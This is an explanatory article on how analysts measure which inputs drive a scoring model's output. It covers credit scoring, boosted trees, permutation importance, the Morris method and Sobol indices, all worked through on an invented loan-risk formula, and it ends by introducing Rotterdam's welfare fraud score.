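# How inputs are weighed, tested and credited when explaining an AI model's score

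## Scores, inputs and a worked example

Banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use statistical models that take in facts about a case and return a score, which is a single number such as a credit risk, a chance of death or a likelihood of fraud. The facts are the inputs, also called features, factors or variables. Explaining a score means finding out which inputs affect it, how much each one counts, and whether they act separately or together.

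Engineers and environmental scientists studied how a model's inputs affect its output before machine-learning researchers did. They call this sensitivity analysis, and the field took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers became fast enough to run a model many times with different inputs. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that current methods for explaining machine-learning models are a form of sensitivity analysis, and that some are older methods with new names.

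### From inputs to a decision

Credit scoring illustrates how a model's score is produced. American retailers and finance companies began using it in the late 1950s, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes the usual method. A model builder collects past accounts, some of which ended in default, and information that predates the outcome. Credit records can yield hundreds of candidate inputs. The builder keeps the best predictors, typically eight to fifteen, and divides each continuous quantity into bands. For example, the bands for the share of a credit limit in use might be "above 90 percent", "50 to 90 percent" and "below 50 percent". Each band carries a number of points, and an applicant's score is the sum of the points.

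The points usually come from logistic regression, which works with log-odds instead of probabilities. If the probability of default is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of about −1.39, while a probability of 50% means log-odds of zero. Because log-odds can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, a builder can add up as many points as needed and still get a valid probability. Going from 10% to 20% raises the log-odds by 0.81, but going from 50% to 60% raises them by only 0.41, so how much an input adds can depend on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds.

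Most credit-scoring systems then convert the result to a range that is easier to read. The common version of the FICO score, the most widely used American credit score, runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a safer borrower.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a cutoff, the value at which "accept" becomes "refuse". The Federal Reserve Board found that each lender picks its own cutoff according to its business strategy, and that many use several, with a different interest rate for each range. Not every score leads directly to an outcome. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

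### The invented score

A score small enough to check by hand makes it easier to keep the later notions apart. Suppose a lender puts three yes-or-no questions to each applicant: L, whether there are late payments; D, whether debt is high; and M, whether the applicant has recently moved house. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The score is

Risk = 10 + 20L + 10D + 20LD

and here, unlike in the FICO score, a higher number means a riskier applicant. The last term, LD, equals 1 only when both answers are yes. M does not appear at all, so a recent move never changes the score, even though the lender collects the answer. Unless stated otherwise, each answer is yes for half of all applicants, and the three answers are independent, meaning that knowing one of them is no help in guessing the others.

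| Late payments (L) | High debt (D) | Score | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 25% |
| yes | no | 30 | 25% |
| no | yes | 20 | 25% |
| yes | yes | 60 | 25% |

The expected value of a quantity is its average over all cases, with each case weighted by its probability. For this score it is (10 + 30 + 20 + 60)/4 = 30. The average can also be taken over part of the population. Applicants with late payments have an expected score of 45, and those without have 15. Many explanation methods do little more than compare averages like these.

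Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean. It is the average of the squared distances from the mean, here (400 + 0 + 100 + 900)/4 = 350. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 18.7 points. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the applicants who score 60, because squaring gives large distances extra weight.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score has a correlation of 0.80 with late payments, 0.53 with high debt and zero with a recent move. Late payments and high debt are independent among the applicants, so their correlation with each other is zero, even though the formula combines L and D in its final term.

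The applicant to be explained has late payments, high debt and a recent move, and scores 60.

An explanation of the score can differ from an explanation of the decision. With a cutoff at 50, the lender refuses only applicants who have both late payments and high debt. With a cutoff at 25, it refuses everyone with late payments and accepts everyone else. High debt then doesn't affect any decision, although it still adds 10 points to the score of an applicant without late payments and 30 to the score of an applicant with them.

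### Why a large model cannot be read directly

Anyone can read the invented formula and, with some patience, a table of points for a dozen inputs. Real credit scores were more complicated even in 2007. According to the Federal Reserve Board, the Classic FICO model consisted of ten separate tables for different groups of borrowers, such as those with serious problems in their credit history, and the same input could carry different points in each.

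Boosted decision trees take this much further. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the inputs that ends in a number. If the first question is about late payments and the second, on both branches, is about debt, the tree has four end points and reproduces the invented score exactly. Boosting builds a model by adding up many small trees, fitted one after another so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.

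Suppose a boosting program has the applicants and their invented scores but not the formula, and each tree may contain only one question. The program starts by predicting the mean, 30, for everyone. The most useful first question is about late payments, so the first tree subtracts 15 points if the answer is no and adds 15 if it is yes. The second tree splits on debt and subtracts or adds 10. The predictions, in the order of the table, are now 5, 35, 25 and 55, each wrong by 5 points. More one-question trees can't reduce these errors. Among applicants with late payments, one group's prediction is 5 too high and the other's is 5 too low, so the errors cancel, as they do however a single question divides the applicants. A single tree with two successive questions removes the remaining error because it can put applicants with both problems in their own group. Real programs usually shrink each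 correction, so they need many more trees.

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had 100 trees by default. If each tree allows six questions in a row, it can have 64 end points, and the whole model can contain 6,400 numbers. A case's score is the sum of 100 of them. The question about late payments may appear in dozens of trees, each time after different earlier questions, and its overall effect isn't recorded anywhere in the model. Tabulating the results is also impractical, because 300 yes-or-no inputs give 44,850 pairs that might act together and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases. This is why Scholbeck and colleagues count boosted trees as "black boxes", a term they also use for models whose workings are open to inspection but too complex for a person to follow.

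Builders accept that these models are hard to explain because they predict well. Jiang and colleagues compared three families on 1,815 tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as loan files). Boosted trees performed best on 31.6% of them and neural networks on 33.9%. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets, performed best on the remaining 34.5%. Boosted trees did especially well where inputs had lopsided distributions, as sums of money often do. All three families are hard to interpret, so switching from one to another would not solve the explanation problem. The comparison did not include a simple table of points, so it does not show how much accuracy a lender would lose by going back to one.

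Gradient boosting, the standard form of the technique, was the most common type of model in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, with 32% of reported AI uses. That share has probably fallen since. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in the 2026 survey, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), while the large general-purpose models behind it made up 17% of uses in 2024. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). A smaller share of a growing total also does not mean that firms have retired their scoring models. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, a May 2026 paper, still describes ensembles of trees as widely adopted in finance and healthcare.

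### One case and all cases

An explanation can be local, concerning one applicant, or global, concerning the model as a whole. In sensitivity analysis, according to Scholbeck and colleagues, a local study stays at a single point and changes one input while holding the rest constant, whereas a global study varies all inputs together over the range of cases. For the applicant who scores 60, removing the late payments lowers the score by 40 points, to 20. Across the whole population, people with late payments score 30 points higher on average than people without them. Both figures are correct, but a reader can easily mistake one for the other if it isn't labelled as local or global.

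*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives an example from lending. Income may settle the decision for one applicant, meaning that nearly everyone with the same income gets the same answer regardless of age. Income can still be a poor summary of the model, because the outcome for other applicants depends on combinations of inputs. The invented score works the same way with a cutoff at 50. Having no late payments fully explains an applicant's acceptance, since no amount of debt could then bring the score to 50. If an applicant does have late payments, that fact alone doesn't settle the decision.

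*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) distinguishes the inputs that are sufficient for a decision from the smallest change that would reverse it. With the cutoff at 50, late payments and high debt together are sufficient to refuse the applicant who scores 60, whether or not they moved recently. The smallest change that would reverse the refusal is to remove either one. An applicant who hears only the sufficient reason might think both problems need fixing, when fixing one would be enough.

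Local explanations are generally easier to produce than global ones. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that, when explanations are limited in complexity, the average error of local explanations is never larger than the error of a global one. It also proves that the complexity of a global explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But an accurate local explanation for one applicant may be of no use for the next.

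### What there is to ask about the applicant

"Why did this applicant score 60?" contains several questions, and they have different answers.

One question is how much weight late payments carry. The formula multiplies L by 20, but it also multiplies LD by 20, so the number in front of L does not give their full weight. Published figures are no clearer. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, told the Federal Reserve Board that payment history accounts for about 35 percent of the score's predictive accuracy. Such a percentage is neither a multiplier in a formula nor a share of anybody's score, though people often call it a weight.

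Another question is how far the score moves when an input changes. Late payments add 20 points if debt is low and 40 if it is high, so the answer must either be for a particular applicant or summarise the effect across all applicants. Sobol indices, for example, summarise it by dividing the score's variance among the inputs and their interactions.

The applicant scores 30 points above the average and 50 points above someone with neither late payments nor high debt, so the number of points to credit to the inputs depends on the comparison. Of the 50 points, 20 come from late payments alone and 10 from high debt alone. The other 20 arise only when both are present, and the formula doesn't determine how to split them. One popular rule, Shapley values, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. In the Bank of England survey, 64% of the AI-using firms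 reported using a method based on Shapley values.

The term 20LD shows that L and D combine in this model. In a model made of 100 trees, someone has to test whether inputs combine. Whether inputs overlap depends on the applicants, not the model. They don't overlap in this invented population, but they often do in real credit files. The Federal Reserve Board gives this as one reason credit models keep so few inputs, because an input that predicts default well by itself may add very little once the others are included.

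These figures explain the score, but not necessarily what causes default. Paying off the debt would lower the applicant's score from 60 to 30, but it might not lower the risk of default, since high debt might only be a sign of some other trouble. Models can also learn effects that contradict what people know about causes, called causal anomalies, and still predict well. The zero for a recent move means only that moving doesn't affect this score, and moving may well push some borrowers into default.

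## What an input's weight means

In a linear model, an input's weight is an exact quantity. The model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here b₀ is a constant, and b₁ is the number of points the score gains when x₁ goes up by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. That number is the same for every applicant.

A logistic model adds its weighted inputs in log-odds. If late payments have a weight of 0.69, having them adds 0.69 to a borrower's log-odds of default. This doubles the odds, because e^0.69 is about 2. A borrower whose probability of default was 10% would rise to 18%, and one at 50% would rise to 67%.

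### Units and spread

Comparing the weights of different inputs is harder, because each weight depends on its input's unit. Suppose the same logistic model has a weight of −0.00002 on income in dollars, which looks negligible beside 0.69. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead, the weight becomes −0.02, but the model's predictions don't change.

The usual remedy is to standardise, measuring each input in standard deviations instead of its original unit. The analyst does this by multiplying the raw weight by the input's standard deviation. (In a linear model, the full standardised coefficient is also divided by the outcome's standard deviation, which changes every weight by the same factor and leaves the ranking the same.) If incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000, the weight on income becomes −0.8. Half of the applicants have late payments, so that input has a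 standard deviation of 0.5 and its weight becomes 0.35, less than half the size of income's.

One standard deviation is an awkward unit for a yes-or-no input, since nobody can move halfway from no to yes. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) proposes dividing numeric inputs by two standard deviations and leaving yes-or-no inputs alone. For an evenly split yes-or-no input, two standard deviations equal the step from no to yes. The weights to compare are then −1.6 for income and the original 0.69 for late payments.

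Standardising also accounts for how much an input varies. Suppose a linear score adds 30 points for late payments and 60 for a past bankruptcy, but only one applicant in 1,000 has gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy then has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so its standardised weight is 1.9 points, against 15 for late payments. It explains very little of the difference between applicants' scores because so few applicants have gone bankrupt, though it still adds 60 points for each one who has.

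A standardised weight depends on the population as well as the model, so two lenders with the same formula but different customers will get different figures. *Sampling and sensitivity analyses tools (SaSAT) for computational modelking* cautions that there is no reason a standard deviation of one input should be comparable with that of another. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* quotes critics who call it "nonsense" to standardise yes-or-no inputs. Standardised weights are a reasonable way to rank inputs within one population, but raw weights are better for working out how a particular applicant's score would change.

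### Curves in place of weights

A single number can't describe an input whose effect levels off or changes direction. Risk might rise steeply with debt up to some point and hardly at all after it. A generalised additive model deals with this by replacing each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

E[y] is the expected outcome, and g is a fixed transformation, such as converting a probability to log-odds. Each f is a function of one input, shifted so that it averages zero over the cases. If every f is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic model. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a model of this family to deaths from pneumonia. Its curve for age runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over.

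Builders often make the curves out of small boosted trees. The one-question trees that approximated the invented score earlier add up to an additive model, and their predictions are the best that any additive model can do there. To get rid of the remaining errors, the model needs functions of two inputs:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

A reader can view each two-input function as a heat map. Including every pair would make the model unreadable, so Caruana and colleagues first fit the single-input curves, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs on the remaining errors and kept the best 10.

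The invented score fits this form exactly, with b₀ = 30. It goes up 15 points if the applicant has late payments and down 15 if not. High debt works the same way, with 10 points. The score also goes up 5 if the applicant has both problems or neither, and down 5 if the applicant has only one. An applicant with both problems gets 30 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 60.

In this version, the step from no late payments to late payments is worth 30 points, although the original formula has 20 in front of L. Both versions give every applicant the same score. The 20 is the effect at low debt, and the 30 is the average of the effects at low and high debt. So even if a lender publishes its formula, the weight of an input that interacts with another depends on how the lender wrote the formula.

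### Imitating the model with a linear formula

A model made of 100 boosted trees has no weights or curves to read off, so analysts use substitutes. The simplest is to fit a linear formula to the model itself. The analyst runs many cases through the model, records the scores, and then finds the weights that reproduce those scores with the smallest mean squared error. The actual outcomes play no part. For the invented score, the result is

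5 + 30L + 20D

with a weight of zero on M. This gives the applicant 55 instead of 60. The formula's predictions are the same as those of the one-question trees, each wrong by 5 points. The mean squared error is 25, and the score's variance is 350, so the imitation accounts for 93% of the variance. Anyone who reports such weights should report this figure too, since the weights look just as definite when the imitation is poor.

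The weights are those of the linear formula that comes closest to the model for these applicants, so they would change with different applicants. If only 10% of people had high debt, the best weight on late payments would be 22 instead of 30, even though the model would be the same. Fitting the formula only to cases close to one applicant gives a local explanation.

### Shuffling an input or leaving it out

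Two other substitutes measure changes in the model's errors, so they need cases with known outcomes. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst measures the model's average error on a set of test cases, then shuffles one input's values among those cases, so that each applicant gets somebody's late-payment answer at random, while everything else stays the same. The analyst then runs the same model again without retraining it. The input's importance is the increase in average error. Because the result depends partly on how the values happen to be shuffled, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, advise repeating the shuffle and averaging the results.

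In leave-one-out refitting, the analyst also removes the input from the training data, fits a new model by the same procedure, and subtracts the original model's error from the new model's.

Suppose the invented formula is true, so the model starts with no error. For late payments, the two methods then work out as follows.

| Late payments | High debt | True value | Prediction if shuffling changes L | Prediction after refitting without L |
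|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| yes | no | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| no | yes | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| yes | yes | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Shuffling changes the answer for only half of the applicants, because the others happen to receive the answer they already had. The squared errors for the changed half are 400, 400, 1,600 and 1,600, which average 1,000, so the mean squared error over all applicants rises from 0 to 500. The refitted model predicts the average for each level of debt. It is wrong for everyone but by half as much, and its mean squared error is 250. For high debt, the mean squared error is 250 with shuffling and 125 with refitting. For a recent move, both are zero.

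The ratio is two to one because shuffling replaces an answer with another random answer, while refitting replaces it with an average. The squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance, and the squared distance from the average averages the variance. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, prove that with independent inputs and enough data, the standard permutation measure settles at twice the variance that the model can no longer explain without the input. They also found that popular software uses three different calculations under the same name. With independent inputs, one gives half as much as the other two, so late payments would get 250 from one program and 500 from another.

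The refitting figures for late payments and high debt add up to 375, more than the score's total variance of 350. The part of the score that needs both inputs is lost when either one is missing, so it is counted in both figures, and they are therefore not shares of a whole.

Permutation importance measures how much a particular model relies on an input, which is normally what an auditor of a model already in use wants to know. A lender deciding whether to keep paying for a source of data would instead want to refit the model without that input and see how much accuracy is lost. Permutation importance also takes much less computation, because testing every input by refitting requires 300 refits for a model with 300 inputs, and more if training involves chance.

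### When the two rankings disagree

If the inputs are independent and the model is accurate, every permutation figure is twice the refitting figure, so the rankings agree. The rankings can differ when inputs overlap. Suppose the lender buys a second record of late payments that always matches the first, and the existing model ignores it. Shuffling L still raises the error by 500, but refitting without L no longer raises it, because the new model can use the second record. High debt still has a permutation figure of 250 and a refitting figure of 125, so late payments rank first by permutation and high debt ranks first by refitting. Refitting without either record would raise the error by 250, which is why analysts sometimes leave out a whole group of related inputs.

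Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, work out the size of this effect for linear regression. They take the square root of both measures to put them on the same scale as the weights. Permutation importance then equals the weight multiplied by √(2 × the input's variance), which is the standardised weight times a constant. Overlap with other inputs affects it only if it also changes the input's variance. The refitting measure shrinks as the overlap grows. It is proportional to the t-statistic, which is the weight divided by its standard error and measures how strong the evidence is against a weight of zero. In their set-up, the refitting measure equals the weight when inputs are independent, but is 0.60 times the weight when three inputs all have a correlation of 0.83 with one another.

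The refitting formula depends on a conjecture about how the remaining inputs take over the missing one's weight. In simulations with 3 to 12 inputs, the formula closely matched linear regression. Random forests followed the same trends less exactly, and Bladen and colleagues tested them only on data with an underlying linear relationship.

The disagreement also appears in real data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 inputs over 731 days. Both methods ranked temperature and season among the top six inputs, but the rankings differed. Several inputs are bound to share information, such as season and month, since temperature varies considerably with both.

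In a second experiment, Ewald and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew the right answer. Two of the inputs were almost identical and had nothing to do with the outcome, but a linear model with interaction terms learned to add 0.36 times one and subtract 0.36 times the other. These terms cancelled out in the original data. Shuffling either input broke the cancellation, so both appeared to matter, whereas refitting the model gave them no importance, which was correct. The high permutation scores accurately reflected how the model used the inputs, but not how the inputs related to the outcome, because shuffling created combinations of values that never occur in the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who is recorded as retired.

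Refitting has its own weakness, because the answer depends on what the learning procedure can pick up. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on artificial data whose true importances they could calculate. In one set of tests, the outcome depended only on products of inputs, so no input was useful on its own. They ranked the inputs by leave-one-out refitting and selected the top ones, choosing the same number as truly mattered. About 80% of the selected inputs were correct with boosted trees and with pretrained networks such as TabPFN, compared with 37% with elastic net, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. The pretrained networks also gave more accurate estimates of each input's importance than the boosted trees, although the trees had only limited tuning.

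## Sensitivity of the score to each input

To measure how sensitive a score is to an input, the analyst changes that input, runs the model again and records how much the score changes. This requires only the model, whereas permutation importance and refitting require known outcomes. The result depends on the starting case and on whether other inputs change at the same time.

### Changing one input at a time

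For an input that can take any value, the simplest measure is the partial derivative, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score f changes as the input xᵢ changes and the others stay the same. It describes only one point. In a logistic model, for example, the derivative of the probability p is the input's weight times p(1 − p). With the earlier weight of −0.02 on income in thousands of dollars, another $1,000 lowers the probability of default by about 0.5 percentage points for a borrower at 50% and 0.18 points for a borrower at 10%.

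A yes-or-no input has no derivative, so the analyst switches the answer and measures how much the score changes. The changes from switching inputs one at a time don't always add up to the change from switching them together. In the invented score, the separate changes total 30 points for an applicant with neither problem and 70 for the applicant with both, but the two applicants' scores differ by 50 points.

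Local tests can also miss an input completely. Boosted trees change the score only at thresholds, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the trees split on whether a borrower uses more than 50% of a credit limit, a borrower at 49% has the same zero derivative as one at 5%. Changing the input by a larger amount often solves this problem, but not always. Suppose a lender gives a score of 60 to anyone with either late payments or high debt, and 10 to everyone else. If an applicant has both, removing either one leaves the score at 60. Tested this way, both inputs appear to have no effect, though together they account for all 50 points above the minimum.

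One-at-a-time testing also misses most combinations of inputs. With ten yes-or-no inputs, it covers 11 of the 1,024 possible cases. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about continuous inputs. If each of ten inputs ranges from 0 to 1, the possible cases fill a ten-dimensional cube. Tests that move one input at a time from the centre all stay within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of a three-dimensional cube, but only 0.25% of a ten-dimensional one.

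That figure probably overstates the problem for a credit score, because many combinations of inputs never occur among real applicants. But late payments together with high debt are common enough, and a test that starts from an applicant with neither and changes one input at a time never reaches that combination. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that many had not explored the inputs properly. They consider one-at-a-time testing adequate only for a model that is known to be linear. It remains popular partly because it is easy to interpret, since any change in the score must come from the one input that moved.

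### The Morris method

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a way to keep this advantage without depending on a single starting point. The method, set out in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, repeats the one-at-a-time test from many random places. Each change gives what Morris called an elementary effect:

effect of xᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x₁, …, x_d)] / Δ

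Here d is the number of inputs and Δ is the step size, usually a sizeable fraction of the input's range. For a yes-or-no input, Δ is 1 and the effect is the difference between the two scores.

The analyst picks a random case and runs the model, then changes one input and runs it again. Each later step keeps the earlier changes and changes another input, until every input has changed once. A path takes d + 1 runs for d inputs and gives one effect for each input. In the invented score, a path that starts with three "no" answers and changes L, then D, then M has scores of 10, 30, 60 and 60. The effects are 20 for late payments, 30 for high debt and zero for a recent move. If the path changes D before L, the scores are 10, 20, 60 and 60, so high debt has an effect of 10 and late payments an effect of 40.

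Over many random paths, the effect of late payments is 20 half the time and 40 the other half, which gives a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. The effect of high debt is either 10 or 30, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. For a recent move, the mean and standard deviation are both zero.

The mean of an input's effects measures how much the input matters overall, and the standard deviation measures how much its effect varies from case to case. For an input with many possible values, a large standard deviation can mean either that its effect is nonlinear or that it interacts with another input, and the method can't separate the two. A yes-or-no input has only one step, so any variation in its effect must come from an interaction. Analysts usually average the absolute values of the effects, because an input that raises some scores and lowers others could otherwise have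 a mean of zero.

The method's main attraction is that it needs few model runs. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) applies it to a simplified model of a river and a dyke that protects industrial buildings. The model has eight inputs and calculates how far the river overflows and what the dyke costs. Five paths, or 45 runs, were enough to show that the river's width, the length of the stretch and the upstream water level had no influence on either result.

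The ranking is rough because there are so few runs. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) points out that the large steps can miss effects that occur over much shorter distances, and that the method doesn't separate an input's effect alone from its effect in combination with others.

### Splitting the variance

Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, does separate them. It has the same form as the additive models with pairs described earlier, but continues up to a function of all inputs together:

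f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Functional ANOVA takes a finished model and finds all of its component functions, whereas the builder of an additive model chooses which functions to include. Each function must average zero over any one of its inputs, and if the inputs are independent, only one set of functions meets this condition. The constant f₀ is the mean score. The function fᵢ is the average score of cases with a given value of xᵢ, minus f₀. The pair function fᵢⱼ is the average score of cases with given values of xᵢ and xⱼ, minus f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ.

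For the invented score, these functions are the steps of 15, 10 and 5 points given earlier. To write them as a formula, let l = L − ½ and d = D − ½. Each is then either −½ or ½ and averages zero. Substituting them into the original formula gives

Risk = 30 + 30l + 20d + 20ld

Because the answers are independent, the last three terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the score. Both l and d have a variance of 1/4. Their product is always −1/4 or 1/4, so it has a variance of 1/16.

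| Term | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 30l | 900 × 1/4 = 225 | 0.643 |
| 20d | 400 × 1/4 = 100 | 0.286 |
| 20ld | 400 × 1/16 = 25 | 0.071 |
| All three | 350 | 1 |

These shares are Sobol indices. An input's first-order index counts only its separate effect, which is 0.643 for late payments and 0.286 for high debt. Its total index also includes every interaction involving the input, which gives (225 + 25)/350 = 0.714 for late payments and (100 + 25)/350 = 0.357 for high debt. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Both indices are zero for a recent move.

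The indices can also be written without the functions, as *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) does in adapting them to measure how much analysts' choices affect a result:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Y is the score, and the vertical bar means "given". The first formula measures how much the variance of the score would fall, on average, if someone learned xᵢ. Among applicants with late payments, the scores are 30 and 60, with a variance of 225. Among those without, they are 10 and 20, with a variance of 25. Learning whether an applicant has late payments therefore reduces the variance from 350 to an average of 125, a reduction of 225.

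The second formula measures how much variance would remain if every input except xᵢ were known. This is 250 for late payments and 125 for high debt. Both match the earlier refitting figures.

Because variance uses squares, Sobol indices exaggerate differences between inputs. The average effect is 30 points for late payments and 20 for high debt, a ratio of 1.5, but the ratio of their first-order indices is 2.25.

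Sobol indices can also detect effects that linear weights miss. In the river model, Iooss and Lemaître fitted a linear formula to the dyke's cost. The formula accounted for 70% of the variance and gave the dyke's height a share of zero, but the height had a first-order index of 12.5% and a total index of 18.1%. A linear formula can miss an input like this if the cost falls over part of the input's range and rises over the rest. The river's flow had the largest influence, with a first-order index of 35.5% and a total index of 48.2%.

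### Estimating the indices

The invented score has only four distinct cases to average over. For a larger model, analysts estimate the averages from random samples. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, calls the definition of the indices fairly obvious and the sampling method the main breakthrough, because the method uses only the model's scores.

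The analyst draws two independent sets of n random cases, A and B. For each input, the analyst makes a third set by copying A and replacing that input with its values from B. Each case in A then has a partner that differs only in that input. Half the average squared difference between the partners' scores is an estimate of the variance in the total index. For late payments in the invented score, the replacement changes the answer half the time, and the score then moves by 20 or 40 points. The average squared difference is 500, and half of that is 250.

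For the first-order index, the analyst instead pairs each case in B with its hybrid, which shares only the value of the input being tested. Multiplying the two scores in each pair, averaging the products and subtracting the squared mean score gives the variance due to that input alone. The average product is 45 × 45 = 2,025 when both applicants have late payments and 15 × 15 = 225 when neither does. The average across all pairs is 1,125, and subtracting 30² = 900 leaves a variance of 225.

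All this takes n(d + 2) runs of the model. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) reports that a model with 12 inputs needs 14,000 runs or more, about 100 times as many as the Morris method. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs. The number of runs is a serious obstacle for engineering simulations, where a single run can take hours, but most scoring models are much faster. With 315 inputs and n = 1,000, the analyst needs 317,000 runs, which take about five minutes at a thousandth of a second each. Estimating every interaction is still infeasible, because d inputs have 2^d − 1 indices.

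If the model is slow, the analyst can fit a faster imitation to a small number of runs and sample from that, though the imitation's errors carry over into the indices. Iooss and Lemaître used 70 million runs to estimate the indices for the dyke's cost precisely. An imitation fitted to 100 runs gave indices within 4.3 percentage points of those estimates.

Another shortcut is to average the squared derivative over many random points. Kucherenko and Iooss show that, for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total index can't exceed this average divided by the product of π² and the score's variance. An input with a small average must therefore be unimportant. The calculation can be very quick, since reverse-mode differentiation finds all the derivatives at a point with at most four to six times the computation of one run. However, the bound requires a smooth model. In boosted trees the derivative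 is zero almost everywhere, so the average would be zero even for the most important input.

Researchers can also calculate the functions themselves. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) does this for models such as boosted trees. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, note that the TreeHFD algorithm is limited to shallow trees. They derive an exact formula for inputs with a fixed list of possible values, and it works even if the inputs are correlated. An ordinary computer can calculate every function for up to about 10,000 possible combinations of values, which is enough for 13 yes-or-no inputs. For larger models, Ferrere and colleagues keep the single-input functions and put everything else into a remainder.

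### Which index to use

First-order indices help decide which input to study first. If a lender can verify only one answer before scoring an applicant, checking for late payments removes an expected 64% of the variance, and checking for high debt removes an expected 29%. The sum of the first-order indices measures how well the inputs' separate effects describe the model. For the invented score, the sum is 0.929, the same 93% that the best linear imitation accounted for.

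Total indices help an analyst decide which inputs to fix at a single value to simplify the model. Sobol′ proves that the resulting mean squared error, as a fraction of the score's variance, is never smaller than the total index. If the analyst chooses the fixed value at random, the error is more likely than not to be less than three times the index. Treating every applicant as having low debt gives a mean squared error of 250, which is 71% of the variance and twice the total index for high debt. Fixing the answer about a recent move causes no error.

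In a common sensitivity analysis routine described by Scholbeck and colleagues, analysts first find the important inputs with the Morris method or another test that needs little computation, then apply variance-based methods to those inputs. They argue that machine-learning researchers have paid much less attention to such procedures and often define "importance" as whatever their method measures.

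### Exclusive-or

A low first-order index isn't enough reason to discard an input. The standard counterexample is exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two answers is yes and 0 otherwise. Suppose an online shop serves two countries and flags an order if the billing and delivery countries differ. If both countries are equally likely for billing and for delivery, and the two are independent, the shop flags half of all orders.

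Knowing only the billing country doesn't help to predict the flag, because the chance of a flag is 50% for either country. The average score is the same for both, so the billing country's first-order index is zero. The delivery country's first-order index is also zero, and so is each input's correlation with the score. But once the delivery country is known, the billing country determines the flag. All of the score's variance remains until the billing country is known too. The same is true with the inputs swapped, so both total indices are 1.

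One-at-a-time testing does better here than first-order indices, because changing either country always changes the flag. The Morris method gives effects of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, so their mean is 0, their mean absolute value is 1, and their standard deviation is 1.

The zeros also depend on the even split between countries. If 90% of orders go to the first country, the rule flags 90% of those billed to the second country and 10% of those billed to the first. The billing country's first-order index rises from zero to 0.64, although the rule hasn't changed. Sobol indices depend on the population as well as the model, so an analyst who samples from the wrong population can get a very different ranking.

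### The Rotterdam welfare score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a risk score to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The city built the scoring model with the consulting firm Accenture and trained it on 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023). The model gave each of about 30,000 recipients a score between 0 and 1, and officials referred the top 10% for investigation. In *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports described how it obtained and tested the model.

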